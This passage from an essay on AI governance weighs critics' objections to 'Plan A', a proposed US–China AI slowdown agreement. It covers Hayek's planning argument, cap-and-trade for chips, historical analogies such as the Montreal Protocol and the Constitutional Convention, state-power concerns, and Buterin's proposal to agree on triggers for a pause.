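The team denies that Plan A is central planning, since companies would stay private and no single authority would run AI worldwide. In the comments below the reply, Larsen grants that any regulation is in a sense central planning, but notes that the team proposes several cap-and-trade schemes, which he considers the most libertarian way to regulate AI.

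A cap on chips would let companies trade permits, like the American cap on sulfur dioxide. If the price of a permit rose tenfold, officials would learn that the cap was making users give up a great deal, although they still wouldn't know how dangerous more chips would be. Guarded data centers and inspections also require mainly technical knowledge, which experts can have. Larsen admits that limits on new algorithms are harder to arrange through a market. Regulators would have to judge lines of research whose results nobody knows yet, so Krier's complaint is much stronger against these limits. Publishing the evidence for each ban would let outsiders find mistakes, but it would not reveal what the banned research would have discovered.

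The plan's economic parts are the most vulnerable to Hayek's argument. According to Alexander, the two powers restrict AI-driven growth to special zones that both can monitor, and Americans receive a yearly dividend that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Krier doubts the economy will grow by 50% in 2032. He says the model behind these numbers leaves far too little time between AIs being able to do a task and firms being able to legally and reliably replace almost all workers with robots. Slower growth would automatically mean smaller dividends, but officials choosing where and how fast industry may expand would need the local knowledge that Hayek thought they lacked.

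But the safety measures don't need such dramatic growth. Mowshowitz doesn't endorse Plan A as written and finds its economic forecasts too optimistic, but he thinks the plan would survive a much smaller economic effect. A government could adopt the inspections and the ceiling without the zones or the dividend.

Governments can agree in advance to revise a plan as they learn more. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to cut the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer by half and to review the science regularly. By 1990 they had agreed to phase those chemicals out completely. Manufacturers, not diplomats, developed the substitutes. An agreement on AI would lack two advantages that the protocol had: scientists could measure the ozone layer directly, and no country could strengthen its military by secretly making the banned chemicals.

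Popper's argument that nobody can predict future discoveries also applies less to Plan A than to an ordinary long-term plan, because Plan A doesn't specify how researchers will solve alignment, though it does depend on when they solve it. One critic whom Mowshowitz cites points out that alignment has to be hard enough for the world to need the plan, but easy enough to solve before the agreement falls apart. If two years of work would be enough, a ten-year delay wastes eight. If the work takes 40 years, the treaty will probably fail first. Nobody knows how long the work will take, and the plan's flexible timing helps only as long as both governments are willing to wait. Soares thinks a failed attempt might still be useful, because it could persuade world leaders to stop altogether.

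### Improvising with things already built

Krier dislikes detailed scenarios because they fix assumptions that readers must then accept, and mix forecasts with recommendations. He compares stacking disputed assumptions to making a highly leveraged bet. The team concedes that it could have separated the two better, but otherwise defends planning with Dwight Eisenhower's remark that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything". It says the Allied landings in Normandy soon departed from their plan but would have been hopeless without one.

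The Normandy example is better than the team's brief mention suggests. The Allies towed two artificial harbors across the English Channel, and within two weeks a storm had wrecked the American one. American crews then improvised by unloading supplies directly onto the beach, using ships, vehicles and trained men that planners had assembled long before. But the Allies had a common enemy and a supreme commander, and had learned from earlier landings, whereas the United States and China would each be planning partly against the other.

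Planning also exposes contradictions. The team says it often had to drop an attractive idea because it conflicted with another part of the scenario. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), Larsen says the team still has "tons of uncertainty" and asks others to write competing scenarios, since difficulties can be easy to miss when proposals stay abstract. Finding these problems is a good reason to write plans, but a much weaker reason to carry out any particular plan.

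Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, made the case for improvisation in *New Sages Unrivalled*, published before Plan A. He says there is ultimately no plan for the era to come, and is heartened that "America has always winged it". His example is the Constitutional Convention of 1787. He writes that weeks beforehand, the founders had little idea what the Constitution should contain and had only "principles, knowledge, wisdom, and chutzpah" to rely on.

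That understates how much James Madison prepared. He had spent months studying why earlier confederations failed, and in April 1787 he sent George Washington an outline of a new national government. The Virginia delegates opened the convention's main debate with a plan based largely on his ideas. The convention then rejected important parts of it, including a national veto over state laws. The delegates improvised from a written draft and added a procedure for amending the result. Their example supports preparing a revisable plan at least as strongly as it supports having no plan.

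Ball has a stronger reason for resisting early rules. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that his big concern is that "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic" and so bring about the world we are trying to avoid. This applies the argument from irreversibility to regulation, and it is strongest against a treaty that takes years to negotiate and is hard to change. Ball has since taken a job in the industry, as Krier already had. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he announced he would build a team to shape the company's policy on frontier AI. Their jobs don't make their arguments wrong, and Alexander also has a stake in the plan he helped write.

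Even trial and error needs some institutions in place beforehand. Krier's exception for biosecurity requires somebody to test models for dangerous biological skills and somebody with the authority to withhold those models. He also notes that companies and researchers are already developing outside audits, tests for dangerous abilities and ways to monitor a model's reasoning. Both he and the team consider this work useful, but he presents it as a reason not to declare an emergency, while the team takes it as progress on its own plan.

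Governments also need to prepare their powers in advance. The United States was able to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 because it already had export-control laws. It has nothing similar in place for a joint halt with China. If both governments saw an alarming result in 2029 and wanted to halt, neither could check that the other had done so, because the monitoring technology would still be a year or two away. That would be too late if the danger were only months away, as the team thinks possible. Developing the technology now would keep a joint halt possible without committing anyone to Plan A.

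Governments may also act in a crisis even if nobody has prepared. Mowshowitz recalls that in 2020 they imposed lockdowns that would have seemed absurd shortly before, and argues that more planning in January and February would have been extremely valuable. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change comes in crises, when whoever has a plausible plan ready prevails. Without a prepared plan, governments may therefore adopt a hasty one. But a bad plan could also prevail because it was ready, which is another reason to want several.

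### Objections that don't depend on uncertainty

Some of Krier's objections to Plan A would also hold even with a perfect forecast. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* usefully separates reasons to think the plan would fail by its own standards from reasons to think it would destroy things the critic values. Objections about state power mostly belong to the second group.

Krier says the worst horrors of the past usually came from governments, not commerce. He fears that monitoring data centers and shutting down 90% of the computing power used for training would give states the means of repression. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the plan violates at least the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. Both objections would still apply if somebody proved that superintelligence would arrive in 2030, although people might then accept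 more state power to avoid a greater danger.

The team answers that the American government can already take control of AI companies or block their models, and that transparency would let the public and foreign governments see what the American government sees. One reader objected that a president who used those powers today would lose political support and might lose in court. The objection is fair, because officials who have to fight to use a power are more constrained than officials who can use it routinely. Larsen accepts that greater government involvement is a drawback for anyone who expects governments to misuse it.

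Other critics reject the plan because they don't expect superintelligence soon, or don't think it would be so powerful. The journalist Timothy B. Lee describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who don't. Naam expects that steeply diminishing returns will prevent AI from improving itself very quickly. If they are right, Plan A would impose large burdens for little benefit, and Mowshowitz agrees that anyone who holds this view should oppose it. But this objection relies on a forecast about technology, so someone who is confident that superintelligence won't come by 2040 can't also argue that nobody can foresee what AI will do.

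Larsen suspects that disbelief in superintelligence explains most of his dispute with Krier. Krier says this misses the point, because he questions whether such abilities must come in a single entity with its own drives, not whether they are possible. A commenter similarly objected that people can expect very capable AI and still doubt that factories, laws and customers will change as fast as the team predicts.

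Mowshowitz accepts Cowen's premise but draws the opposite conclusion about planning. In *AI #176 Part 2*, he writes that the effects of transformational technologies have historically been hard to predict, and that people often miss the biggest drawbacks.

### Agreeing on triggers

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says he has no idea whether superintelligence is close or AI is a normal technology. He would lean toward Plan A in the first case and toward its critics in the second. He calls the plan naive, but thinks every other option would be "naive squared" if superintelligence were coming in 2030. In either case, he supports defensive work such as more secure software, protection against pandemics and reliable food supplies.

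Buterin proposes that the two sides agree now on triggers. His suggestions include very severe pandemics, unemployment above 25%, and some event involving killer robots. If enough of these happened within a set period, everyone would become much more open to a slowdown or pause.

The two sides can make this deal because they disagree about how likely the triggers are to be met. Suppose a skeptic puts the chance at 5%, a worried person puts it at 60%, and a slowdown would be a loss of 100 units to the skeptic. The skeptic's expected loss from the promise is then only 5 units, while the worried person sees a 60% chance of getting a slowdown that nobody will grant today. Someone like Buterin, who has no probability to offer, can also sign because the deal covers both outcomes.

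Choosing the triggers is harder. Even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, unemployment reaches only 12%, less than half of Buterin's threshold. A severe pandemic might have nothing to do with AI, so the agreement would need a way to establish the cause. Buterin's examples are also harms that would already have happened when the agreement took effect, and it might then be too late to act. A trigger based on what models can do would give more warning. For example, governments could agree to act when independent testers find that an AI can carry out most AI research without human help. Skeptics might readily accept this trigger, because many of them don't expect AI to reach that point soon.

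Mowshowitz would welcome such a deal if it were credible, but asks who would make it and why anyone should expect them to keep it. He says people have often named red lines for AI and then crossed them with almost no hesitation. Governments have done the same with formal rules. Members of the euro agreed to limit budget deficits to 3% of national income and to punish those that persistently broke the limit. In 2003, after France and Germany had exceeded it, the finance ministers suspended the penalty procedure.

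Buterin's version is especially easy to evade, because "more open-minded" doesn't oblige anyone to do anything. A law could instead reduce the number of computing permits automatically once an independent body confirmed that the triggers had been met. The slowdown would then start unless opponents won a vote to prevent it, whereas a loose promise would require its supporters to win a vote first. A legislature could still repeal the law, and by then AI companies might be richer and more influential than they are now. An international trigger would also need the inspection technology from Plan A, since neither the United States nor China would stop based only on the other's promise.
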